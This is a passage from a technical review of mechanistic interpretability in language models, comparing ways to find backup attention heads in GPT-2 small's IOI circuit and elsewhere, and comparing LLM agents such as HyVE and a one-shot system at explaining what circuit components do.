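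That means a large family of popular scores, including attribution patching and single ablation, can't be guaranteed to find backups. It doesn't show that these scores miss every backup in trained models, and it doesn't cover every experiment a researcher could plan in advance. For example, denoising finds B, and so does removing P and B together. The network's wiring also shows that B feeds the score and N doesn't.

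Proposition 2 concerns what the second sweep measures. With a primary set of two components, S₁ and S₂, the effect of removing B after both are gone is:

B's effect alone + interaction with S₁ + interaction with S₂ + three-way interaction

Suppose any one of S₁, S₂ and B is enough to keep the score at 1. Removing any one or any two of them changes nothing, so the pairwise interactions are zero. Removing all three lowers the score to 0, so the three-way interaction is 1. Testing B with only one primary component removed would not reveal this interaction, but a single test with both removed would.

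The same identity holds for a primary set of any size and for any network, however nonlinear. But the measurement gives only the total interaction, so it doesn't show which primary component the backup replaces, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

### How well it recovers the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. Setting the three name movers' outputs to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight documented backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each of the eleven components separately.

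They then scored the other 141 heads and checked how well each method ranked the eight backups above the rest. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Score | When measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score | Intact model | 0.665 |
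| Ablation effect | After removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the best gradient score | Before and after | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | Before and after | 0.941 |

Heads that were already important still score highly after the removal, so measuring only then isn't enough to identify the heads whose effect appears only after it. Subtracting each head's effect before the removal accounts for most of the improvement. Adding up only the pairwise interactions with the name movers gave 0.927, so higher-order interactions made little difference on this task.

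The choice of heads to remove also matters. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so an equally disruptive intervention isn't enough to make the backups stand out. Freezing the LayerNorm scaling raised the AUC to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the result.

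Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups, and only six of the top 20. Some of the other high-ranked heads may also take part in the repair. Removing the name movers raised the eight documented backups' combined contribution to the right answer by 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads by 1.17.

Using the list of eight as an answer key is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues found these heads by removing the name movers, which favors a method that compares the model before and after that removal. To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second key without removing any heads. It lists five weak heads that attend to the right name and copy it. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this key, while single ablation scored 0.444.

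The researchers also tested whether the chosen heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The chosen heads therefore help preserve the behaviour, but they are not an exact substitute for the documented set. When the researchers removed each group along with the name movers, the resulting logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for the chosen heads and 1.24 for random ones.

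### Other behaviours and models

The evidence beyond IOI backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests in GPT-2 small, with three prompt templates for each of four kinds of primary head. They compared each head's score with how much repair it carried on new prompts, again measured by freezing. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models, from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.1 8B, on repeating a sequence of random tokens. In each model they removed four induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and measured how much worse the model became at the task. In all eight models, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as great as with ten random heads.

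However, the best gradient score from the IOI test did just as well on these models without the second sweep. Removing the heads it chose did an average of 6.9 times as much damage as removing random heads across the six model families, compared with 6.7 times for conditional co-ablation, and each method did better on some models. Damage is also poor evidence that a head is a backup, since removing any important head causes it. On IOI, the heads chosen by the gradient score did the most damage when removed but included none of the documented backups. These results show that conditional co-ablation picks heads that matter in many models, but not that those heads are backups or that only a second sweep could find them.

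### Finding backups without removing anything

Some signals in the intact model do reveal the IOI backups. Like the name movers, the backups attend from the end of the sentence to the right name. Ranking heads by that attention alone gives an AUC of 0.96, slightly higher than conditional co-ablation. Ranking them by how closely their output size correlates with that of the name movers gives 0.93. Neither measurement requires an intervention, so Proposition 1 does not rule out finding these particular backups in advance.

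Part of that success comes from depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers and both signals favour late heads. Among heads in those layers only, attention scores 0.79 and similarity in output size scores 0.78, compared with 0.91 for conditional co-ablation. To use these two signals, a researcher also has to know either which heads are the name movers or that heads of this kind attend to the right name.

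The weights may also help. Gong and colleagues list a weight-based measure of similarity between heads among their comparisons, but give no result for it. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the name movers' write direction aligns with the query weights of later heads. Across ten heads, this alignment correlated at 0.82 with the size of the heads' slopes. In the four larger models, a similar measure gave correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Measuring alignment requires no prompts or model runs, but it predicts only how strongly a head responds, not whether it opposes or supports the name movers. A researcher must again know which heads to start from.

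### Where the primary set comes from

Conditional co-ablation doesn't find its own primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. For IOI, they used Wang and colleagues' name movers. For each of the eight other models, they chose the four heads whose attention on repeated random tokens best fits the induction pattern.

Finding the IOI backups doesn't require removing all three name movers together, since removing only one still gave an AUC of 0.94. Including extra heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. Removing one head from outside the circuit along with the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and removing four lowered it to 0.74.

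An obvious rule is to remove the heads that scored highest in the first sweep. Its success on IOI would depend on the kind of patching. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, the top three heads by denoising are exactly the name movers, while the top three by noising are 8.6 (S-inhibition), 5.5 (induction) and 7.9 (S-inhibition). When Gong and colleagues used the S-inhibition heads as the primary set, the AUC was only 0.69, and with the induction heads it was 0.36.

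A script that used denoising could therefore have found most of the IOI backups in two rounds. But denoising and three heads are easy choices in hindsight, and on a task with no documented backups, a researcher would have more trouble telling whether the script had removed the right heads.

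## Can a fixed set of multi-component interventions replace the follow-up experiment?

Conditional co-ablation finds backups by removing an already identified primary set of components and then running a second sweep. To avoid the second sweep, a researcher has to remove several components together before knowing which ones belong together.

### Counting the runs

The two-round plan takes 285 runs on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The first round removes each head alone, in 144 runs. The second removes the three name movers together with each of the other 141 heads in turn. A fixed set of interventions would have to remove every possible set of four heads, 17,178,876 in all, to cover any three primary heads and any one backup.

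Pairs are more manageable, since there are only 10,296 of them. Testing them might be enough for IOI, because removing a single name mover exposed the backups almost as well as removing all three. A researcher could test every pair on a model this small, using about 37 times as much compute as the two-round plan. But pairs would miss a backup that matters only after two or more other heads are removed, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads.

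Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched in two rounds for heads whose removal improves a model. They removed each head alone, kept the ten with the best results, and tested all 165 pairs and triples from those ten. On new questions, removing the chosen sets raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it relies on the assumption that heads worth removing together also look promising when removed alone. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the best set. If the same plan were used to search for harmful removals, it would tend to drop backup heads in the first round.

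### Removing heads at random

A fixed set of interventions can test many combinations of heads without a separate run for each, because a run that removes many heads tests many combinations at once. If each run removes each head independently with probability 1/10, three particular heads are removed together in one run out of 1,000 on average. At probability 1/2, this rises to one run in eight.

The second figure looks much better, but those masks remove about 72 heads each and may destroy the behaviour. The IOI circuit contains 13 earlier heads that supply the name movers with information. If a backup's effect shows only when all three name movers are removed and all 13 earlier heads remain, then masks that remove half the heads meet that condition once in 65,536 masks. Removing a tenth of the heads raises this to about once in 3,900, and the best possible removal rate gives about once in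 2,300. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the behaviour can survive some damage, but it shows why removing more heads doesn't always make a backup's effect easier to detect.

Restricting the masks to part of the model helps. GPT-2 small's last three layers have 36 heads, including all the name movers and all the documented backups but none of the 13 earlier heads. If 800 masks each remove a random half of those 36, about 100 will remove all three name movers, and about half of those will also remove any given backup. This fixed set is nearly three times the size of the two-round plan but far smaller than the list of all pairs. However, the other late heads also vary from mask to mask, which makes the comparison noisier, and those layers are easier to choose in hindsight. Covering the whole model in four blocks of three layers would take 3,200 masks and miss interactions between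 blocks.

Random masks can also reveal a backup's effect. In the invented network with a primary P, a backup B and an irrelevant part N, the score stays at 1 unless P and B are both gone. If each part is missing from half the runs, removing B lowers the score by 1 when P is gone and by nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5. Removing N never changes the score. A fixed set of joint removals can therefore separate B from N, which the intact model's activations, gradients and single ablations couldn't do. It can't separate B from P, because P's average effect is also 0.5, but an ordinary run shows which of the two the network normally uses.

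### Fewer runs when few heads matter

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used random masks, each removing several heads at once, to find the heads that a skill such as arithmetic depends on most. They measured accuracy under each mask and modeled it as a sum of single-head effects, using a fitting method that sets most of them to zero. This requires on the order of k log(N/k) masks, where N is the number of heads and k is the number that matter. In their experiments, it took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a repeated greedy search that removes heads one at a time, with comparable accuracy. Although the masks are joint interventions, the method isn't meant to find interactions between heads, which it treats as noise.

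A sequential search for strong single effects needs a similar number of runs. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) looks for individual channels in MLP outputs that a model needs, for example, to answer arithmetic questions correctly. Its algorithm ablates a large group of channels, discards the group if its effect is confidently below a threshold, and otherwise splits it and tests the parts. It found 97.0% of the strongest channels with 2.14% of the work of testing every one. In theory, the number of runs is on the order of k log(N/k) + k, which is no better than for random masks. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so this doesn't settle which needs fewer runs on a given model. But when a few components have strong separate effects, there is no sign of the large adaptivity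 gap seen with the row of 20 logic gates.

The group search can also miss a channel whose effect is hidden when its group is tested together. For instance, if one channel helps and another harms, their group may appear to have no effect, so the algorithm never searches within it. A fixed set of random masks would, in some runs, mask one of the two channels but not the other.

### Recovering interactions from designed masks

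SPEX, a method from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, does look for interactions. It was developed for the words in a prompt, but it can use any parts that a researcher can switch off. The method describes the model's score with one number, called a Fourier coefficient, for every possible group of parts. To calculate a group's coefficient, average the score over all masks, counting it as positive when the mask removes an even number of the group's members and negative when it removes an odd number. The network with P, B and N has these coefficients:

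| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| No parts | 0.75 |
| P | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 |
| P and B | −0.25 |
| Any group containing N | 0 |

Adding the coefficients with the right signs gives the score for any mask. If P and B are both removed, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The coefficient for P and B together measures their interaction.

With 144 heads there are 2^144 coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that those involve few heads. It chooses masks in linked patterns, so that each measurement adds many coefficients into one total, and most totals contain at most one large coefficient. It then repeats the masks with different sets of heads switched between masked and unmasked. A total changes sign if its large coefficient belongs to a group with an odd number of switched heads. After enough repetitions, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group, and an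 error-correcting code allows for some errors in that pattern.

None of the masks depends on an earlier result, so all the runs can happen in parallel. With Kang and colleagues' settings, which are designed for interactions among up to about five parts, the formula gives about 27,500 runs for 144 heads. That is far fewer than the 17 million possible sets of four heads, but nearly 100 times the 285 runs of the two-round plan. The extra runs make it possible to search without a primary set.

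*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. The method uses ordinary random masks and fits the results with boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method that builds up larger interactions from smaller ones. Backups fit the assumption, since P and B in the table have large coefficients separately as well as together. But the coefficients shrink as redundancy grows. If any one of 11 heads were enough to preserve a behaviour, every coefficient would be only 1/2,048 under masks that remove half the heads. Real backups repair only part of the damage, so they may be easier to detect.

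Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions about American history. They ran separate experiments on early, middle and late layers. Each experiment covered three layers, with 96 heads in total, and measured accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of those heads. That took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used ProxySPEX, fitted to these measurements, to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned using a fit without interactions or the best of 5,000 random subsets of the target size. So a fixed set of interventions found interactions that helped predict the effects of new removals.

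It is less clear what those interactions are. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that heads in early layers contributed almost independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers and were mostly between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so one can't respond to the removal of another as a later backup can. The experiment also rescaled each layer's output to compensate for missing heads, so removing one head strengthened the others in its layer. This rescaling creates some interaction by itself, but it doesn't obviously explain why interactions increased with depth. The study also had no list of known backups to check the results against.

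### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A much smaller battery uses only single interventions, but runs them in both directions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections into a component by how their effects combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Changing one input has these effects:

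| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the gate | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Restores the gate |
| ADDER | Removes part of the output | Restores part of the output |

Connections found only by noising are labelled AND, those found only by denoising are labelled OR, and those found by both are labelled ADDER. The noising and denoising sweeps can run together, since neither depends on the other's results. Chen and colleagues also added the idea to ACDC and edge pruning, which are sequential with or without it.

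The labels on IOI in GPT-2 small were checked by removing one or two inputs from each gate. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing the second added substantial damage. The OR gates mostly received connections from heads with the same function, as expected of backups. On three tasks, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising also hurt the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone.

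The labels depend on the cutoff a researcher uses to decide which connections matter. If the noising list is longer than the denoising list, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising list and be mislabeled as AND connections. Chen and colleagues address this by making the lists equally long, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, and both sweeps can miss gates nested inside other gates. In the made-up network whose output requires D and either A or B, neither sweep revealed A, and finding it required a joint intervention that held D at its clean value. Running both directions therefore improves on noising alone for little extra compute, but it can't replace every follow-up experiment.

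### Witnesses and averaged set effects

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) combine joint interventions with witness pinning, which stops backups from responding. After patching a set of heads, they hold some later heads, the witnesses, at their values from the starting run. In the example of the two rock throwers, this means holding fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw has an effect again.

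On IOI, ordinary noising gave the backup name movers a group effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. When effects were averaged over different choices of witnesses, the primaries had 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Pinning mainly corrects the undervaluing of the primaries. Patching the backups together with the primaries can expose the backups' part in the joint effect. Patching a single head while pinning every later head is the same as path patching from that head to the output, which Wang and colleagues did in their first sweep. Neither the joint patch nor the single-head patch requires earlier results.

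Because nobody knows in advance which heads to patch together or which to pin, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a quantity that averages over many choices of both, the witness-integrated set effect. They estimate it directly with a Monte Carlo method, which means by random sampling:

1. Choose several set sizes and draw random sets of heads of each size.
2. For each set, draw witnesses from the later heads, patch the set, and measure the effect.
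3. For each head and set size, subtract the average effect of sets without the head from the average effect of sets with it.
4. Average these differences over the set sizes to get the head's score.

The third step compares sets of the same size because larger sets usually do more damage, whichever heads they contain. A script could draw every set before the first run, so this version is a fixed battery. But it needs many sets for each head, and the researchers used it only on smaller models.

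Their main method, JuntaLearner, searches for sets with large effects. It gives each head a number that controls how likely the head is to be drawn, and all the numbers start equal. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw several sets of the current size, favouring heads with higher numbers.
2. Patch each set, with or without witnesses, and measure the effect on the same prompt pairs.
3. Use a backward pass to estimate how including each head would change the effect, and adjust the numbers to favour sets with larger effects.
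4. Move to a smaller set size once the leading heads have settled, or once the current size has used up its share of the steps.

On GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. At the start, three particular heads fall in the same set of 20 about once in 430 draws. If they rank highly in early results, later draws will include them together more often. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are removed together, and smaller sets help show which heads were responsible. The final ranking comes from the backward-pass estimates collected over the whole run.

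JuntaLearner runs its interventions in sequence, following rules. A researcher could write down the whole procedure before starting, but not the list of interventions, because the sets it draws depend on earlier results.

### Nearly a tie with exact patching

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence and tracking objects in boxes) in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used faithfulness and two other measures:

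- Removal effect, which they call "kill", is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching all the heads.
- Specificity, which they call "net", is the removal effect minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

Each score averages over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, and has a maximum of 1. These are the means over the fifteen combinations of model and task:

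| Method | Design | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | Sequential | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | Sequential | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | Fixed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | Fixed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Exact patching, unsigned | Fixed | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MAttr | Sequential | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

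The default version of JuntaLearner performs about as well as exact noising of one head at a time. The way the heads were ranked made a much bigger difference. A signed ranking puts the most helpful heads first and the most harmful last, while an unsigned ranking also puts strongly harmful heads near the top. Switching exact patching from an unsigned to a signed ranking raised the removal effect by 0.08, and switching from signed exact patching to JuntaLearner raised it by a further 0.01.

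The tuned version has a clearer lead, especially on specificity, but the comparison favours it. For every combination and measure, the researchers used the configuration that scored highest on that measure, out of the 24 to 76 they had tried. Exact patching had no comparable set of options. Even the default was the configuration with the best median score across each model's five tasks.

Other results are somewhat better for JuntaLearner. With default settings, its lowest specificity on any combination was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for signed exact patching. On Llama 3.1 8B, JuntaLearner with default settings beat every fixed method on all three measures with the five tasks pooled. A single untuned run also beat exact patching on all three measures across twelve combinations from the MIB benchmark.

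JuntaLearner was also faster on the largest model. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest Llama task, versus 97 for exact patching, and was four to seven times as fast across all the timed runs on that model. Exact patching needs a run for every head, while each of JuntaLearner's backward passes gives information about all the heads at once. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower. A fixed gradient method like EAP also gets information about all the heads from each backward pass, so JuntaLearner's speed isn't evidence that the experiments need to be sequential, though EAP's rankings scored lower.

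Pinning witnesses had mixed results. The researchers estimated each setting's contribution using a statistical model of all their training runs. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it raised specificity but lowered the other two scores, and configurations with pinned witnesses had the best specificity on all five Qwen3 tasks. None of the three default configurations pins any witnesses, so the near tie is not evidence for or against pinning.

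Joint interventions seem to help a little. The same analysis favoured shrinking sets over single heads on every measure and every model, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the clearest sign that sets matter. However, all nine estimated improvements were smaller than one standard deviation of their uncertainty. Both versions of the method also use earlier results to choose later draws, so this comparison tests the value of sets rather than the value of sequence. Testing sequence would require scoring the Monte Carlo ranking on the same measures with the same amount of computation.

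### Whether the scores would register a missed backup

Interactions between heads are large on IOI, yet a method that ignores them does well. One possible reason is that a circuit can score well on these measures without its backup heads.

Faithfulness is the least sensitive measure. Testing it involves keeping the circuit intact and patching everything else, so the name movers keep working and a missing backup lowers the score only slightly. Chen and colleagues found the same with OR gates. Their more complete circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, which they concede makes it hard to show that the extra connections improve on earlier work.

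The removal effect should be more sensitive, because the heads outside the circuit can still respond. If a circuit contains the name movers but not the backups, the backups will take over when the researchers patch it. In the ablations by Gong and colleagues, removing both the name movers and the backups did more than four times as much damage as removing the name movers alone. A ranking that put the name movers first and the backups last would therefore do badly at small circuit sizes.

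But a ranking can avoid this penalty without finding any backups. The three heads with the largest noising effects on IOI are two S-inhibition heads and an induction head, which help determine which name the name movers avoid. The backups attend to the same name as the name movers, so they probably depend on the same information. Patching the earlier heads would then disable both groups. Exact noising ranks those heads near the top, which may be why it scores so well on removal effect. Specificity starts from the same removal effect, so it has the same weakness.

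Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. It is better suited to finding missing backups, because removing the name movers should damage a circuit without backups much more than the full model. When Gong and colleagues added the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation to an IOI circuit without its backups, its incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24. A test like this, or a check of where each method ranks the eight documented backups, would show more about whether a fixed battery can replace the second sweep than another average over small circuits. Experimenters would still have to choose which heads to remove, and that choice strongly affected the result in the original IOI study.

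## Does explaining what a component does need experiments designed along the way?

After researchers locate a circuit, they still have to explain what each component does. There are far too many possible prompts to list, so an experimenter who writes prompts along the way might have an advantage over one who has to write them all at the start.

Haklay and colleagues made the closest direct comparison when they tested their agent against a one-shot system on six published circuits.

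### An agent against a single pass

Both systems use Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and both are told at the start which components belong to the circuit. The main tools for both are attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a component's output into token probabilities as if the model ended there.

The agent and the one-shot system both start with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. The one-shot system also gets patching results that use ten counterfactual prompts drawn at random from the task's dataset, but it can't get any further evidence. The agent runs its own experiments until it settles on a description. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Because the agent starts with most of the one-shot system's evidence, the comparison mainly tests what the agent's own experiments added.

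In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In the examples the agent cited from its starting results, the head put more than 80% of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent wrote five hypotheses, including that the head identifies recipients and that it simply favours names near the start of the sentence. It tested them with sentences about talking and listening, with the names in reverse order, and with three people instead of two. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and doesn't respond the same way to companies or planets.

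To score the descriptions, Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 to match each one to the closest published description of a group of components in that circuit. A description counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the component's own group. Claude also sorted the components into groups based on their descriptions, and the researchers compared these groups with the published ones. Across the six circuits, neither system consistently matched the human analyses, and the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system.

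The researchers also measured the quality of the groups without using the published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately the weights that determine what it writes, for every pair of heads in a circuit. The change in output served as the distance between the two heads. They then calculated a silhouette score, which is high when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. It ranges from −1 to 1. These are the average scores on five of the six circuits:

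| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better on the two IOI circuits and the one-shot system did better on the other three. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same system. The two kinds of scoring agree, which makes the tie more believable, although the silhouette score only measures how well the heads are grouped, not whether they are described correctly.

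### Memory, guesswork and noise

The two systems might also have tied because good experiments weren't needed to score well. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the IOI circuit from memory. The researchers could easily have missed this, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly used different terms from the original study. In one run, however, the one-shot system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, which is the original study's term.

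Claude could also guess. It said it didn't recognise the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, which completes prompts such as "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the", but it still outlined an algorithm much like the published one. The scoring makes guessing easier because each circuit has only two to seven published groups. In the circuit for comparing years, one group contains only attention heads and the other only MLP layers, so knowing a component's type is enough to place it correctly.

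Neither system came close to a perfect score on every circuit, so better experiments might still help. But some of the apparent errors may come from the published descriptions, since a system could lose marks for accurately describing a head that was originally mislabelled. In the circuit for tracking objects, the original researchers labelled 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples and found that one, 14.13, attended most strongly to that object only 2% of the time. They also dispute the label of a "previous-token" head in Pythia's IOI circuit.

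The scores also don't reflect how a system reached its answer or how much its description adds. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test its ideas on new kinds of prompts a major advantage, but their measures don't give credit for it. For example, the published description of the name movers doesn't mention companies or planets, so the agent gained no credit if it was right about them and probably lost none if it was wrong.

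To find out whether the systems were using their results at all, the researchers added noise on the IOI task. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The results are intact when α is 0 and completely shuffled when α is 1. Both systems lost little accuracy until α exceeded 0.7, then became much worse. Both must have been using the results, because a system that only recited the published circuit or guessed from the prompts would have kept its accuracy even when α was 1. Researchers in genetics have run related tests with shuffled feedback.

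The small effect at lower noise levels could come from memory, or the results may still have been readable. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. With α at 0.7, "Mary" keeps at least 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and most of the remaining probability goes to random tokens unrelated to the sentence. Anyone comparing several prompts would still see the pattern. The agent could respond to unclear results by running more experiments, yet its accuracy dropped in the same range of noise levels as the one-shot system's.

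The tie is therefore evidence that designing experiments along the way doesn't help much on these circuits. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar circuits, where a model can't rely on memory and has more possible explanations to choose from.

### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses small transformers with known circuits to avoid disputed answers. Each began as a Tracr model, compiled from a short program. The developers of an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, then retrained the models so that their weights looked more natural while each step of the program stayed in its assigned component. Khan and colleagues added a description of what each component does. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components and leaves out IOI because models may have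 memorised it.

One of the circuits takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages those marks over the positions so far.

The researchers' agent, HyVE, explains one component at a time:

1. It plans and runs observations, such as comparing a component's activations on different inputs, without intervening.
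2. It writes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs a causal test of the hypothesis, such as ablation or patching, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis or refutes it.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it writes a new one, up to a limit of three.

HyVE examined the MLP layer that marks each "x" and observed that the layer's output for "x" was far from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly identical. It hypothesised that the layer detects "x", then tested this by replacing the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and vice versa. The two patches produced 97% and 99% of the predicted change. The agent needed only one hypothesis and one test, and a standard list of experiments could have included both patches.

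Khan and colleagues then removed the validation stage, so that the agent's initial hypothesis went straight into the final explanation. They scored how often the agent identified the task that the whole circuit performs, how accurately it described each component, and how often it gave each component the right label out of five. These are the scores with the full loop, followed by the scores without validation:

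| Model running the agent | Task | Component descriptions | Component labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.76 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.68 |

Validation clearly helped Gemini and probably helped Claude. GPT-5.4's drop of 0.03 could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated the full loop three times on 31 of the circuits, the standard deviation of the task score was 0.01 for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and 0.04 for GPT-5.4.

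But this comparison doesn't show that the tests had to come after the hypotheses. Without validation, the agent has no causal evidence. The full loop adds that evidence, targets it at a particular hypothesis, and lets the agent revise its explanation. Khan and colleagues didn't test a version that adds only the causal evidence, by running a standard set of ablations and patches before the agent writes any hypothesis.

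Another ablation removed the observation stage but kept validation. The task score fell to 0.57 for Claude and 0.59 for GPT-5.4, both lower than when validation was removed. Gemini's score fell to 0.73, a smaller drop than when validation was removed. HyVE plans its observations before it has any measurements of the component, so they are closer to a fixed battery than the validation tests are. For two of the three strongest models, this mostly pre-planned stage contributed at least as much to the task score as the tests designed in response to a hypothesis.

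### Where the agents' own tests went wrong

An agent that designs its own tests can design them badly. Human raters scored the agents' test plans from 0 to 2 on how well each would test its hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The three strongest models almost always wrote hypotheses that fitted their observations, so designing good tests was harder for them than forming hypotheses.

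For example, the attention head in the circuit that computes the fraction of "x"s averages evenly over all the positions so far, but one agent described it as attending mainly to the "x"s. An agent proposed testing the head by ablating it and seeing whether the output changed with the fraction of "x"s. Ablation would disrupt the answer whichever way the head spreads its attention. Recording the head's attention weights would distinguish the two accounts, and a researcher could record them for every head in every circuit.

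A good plan helps only if the code runs. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but only 52% of its attempts to execute code finished without an error, compared with 93% of Claude's. The errors included arrays of the wrong shape and misused library functions. GPT-5.4 settled on a supported hypothesis for the fewest components of the three strongest models, while Claude did so for more components than any other model. A researcher who writes a fixed set of experiments has to debug the code only once. Running the agent with Claude cost an average of $1.76 per circuit, with about two components in each circuit.

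Khan and colleagues also compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Claude Code had the same underlying model and information as HyVE but no required sequence of steps. On 31 circuits, both identified the task 76.7% of the time, but HyVE was better at labelling and describing the components. Claude Code ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the circuits. On 12 others it relied on observations, and on the remaining four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

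HyVE is given five examples of inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them over its explanations of the components if the two conflict, so an agent can identify what a circuit does without learning much about its parts. The scores for component descriptions are therefore more relevant to what a component does, and validation raised them by only 0.01 to 0.07. Claude Code was also free to choose each experiment after seeing the last one, and often chose not to intervene. HyVE described components better partly because a rule set in advance required a causal test of every hypothesis.

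### A refuted hypothesis in a larger model

The best example of an earlier result leading to a useful experiment comes from Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten components that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". Three heads carry information about C to the final token. Head 15.3 is the main one, 15.31 is its backup, and 16.1 is a further backup.

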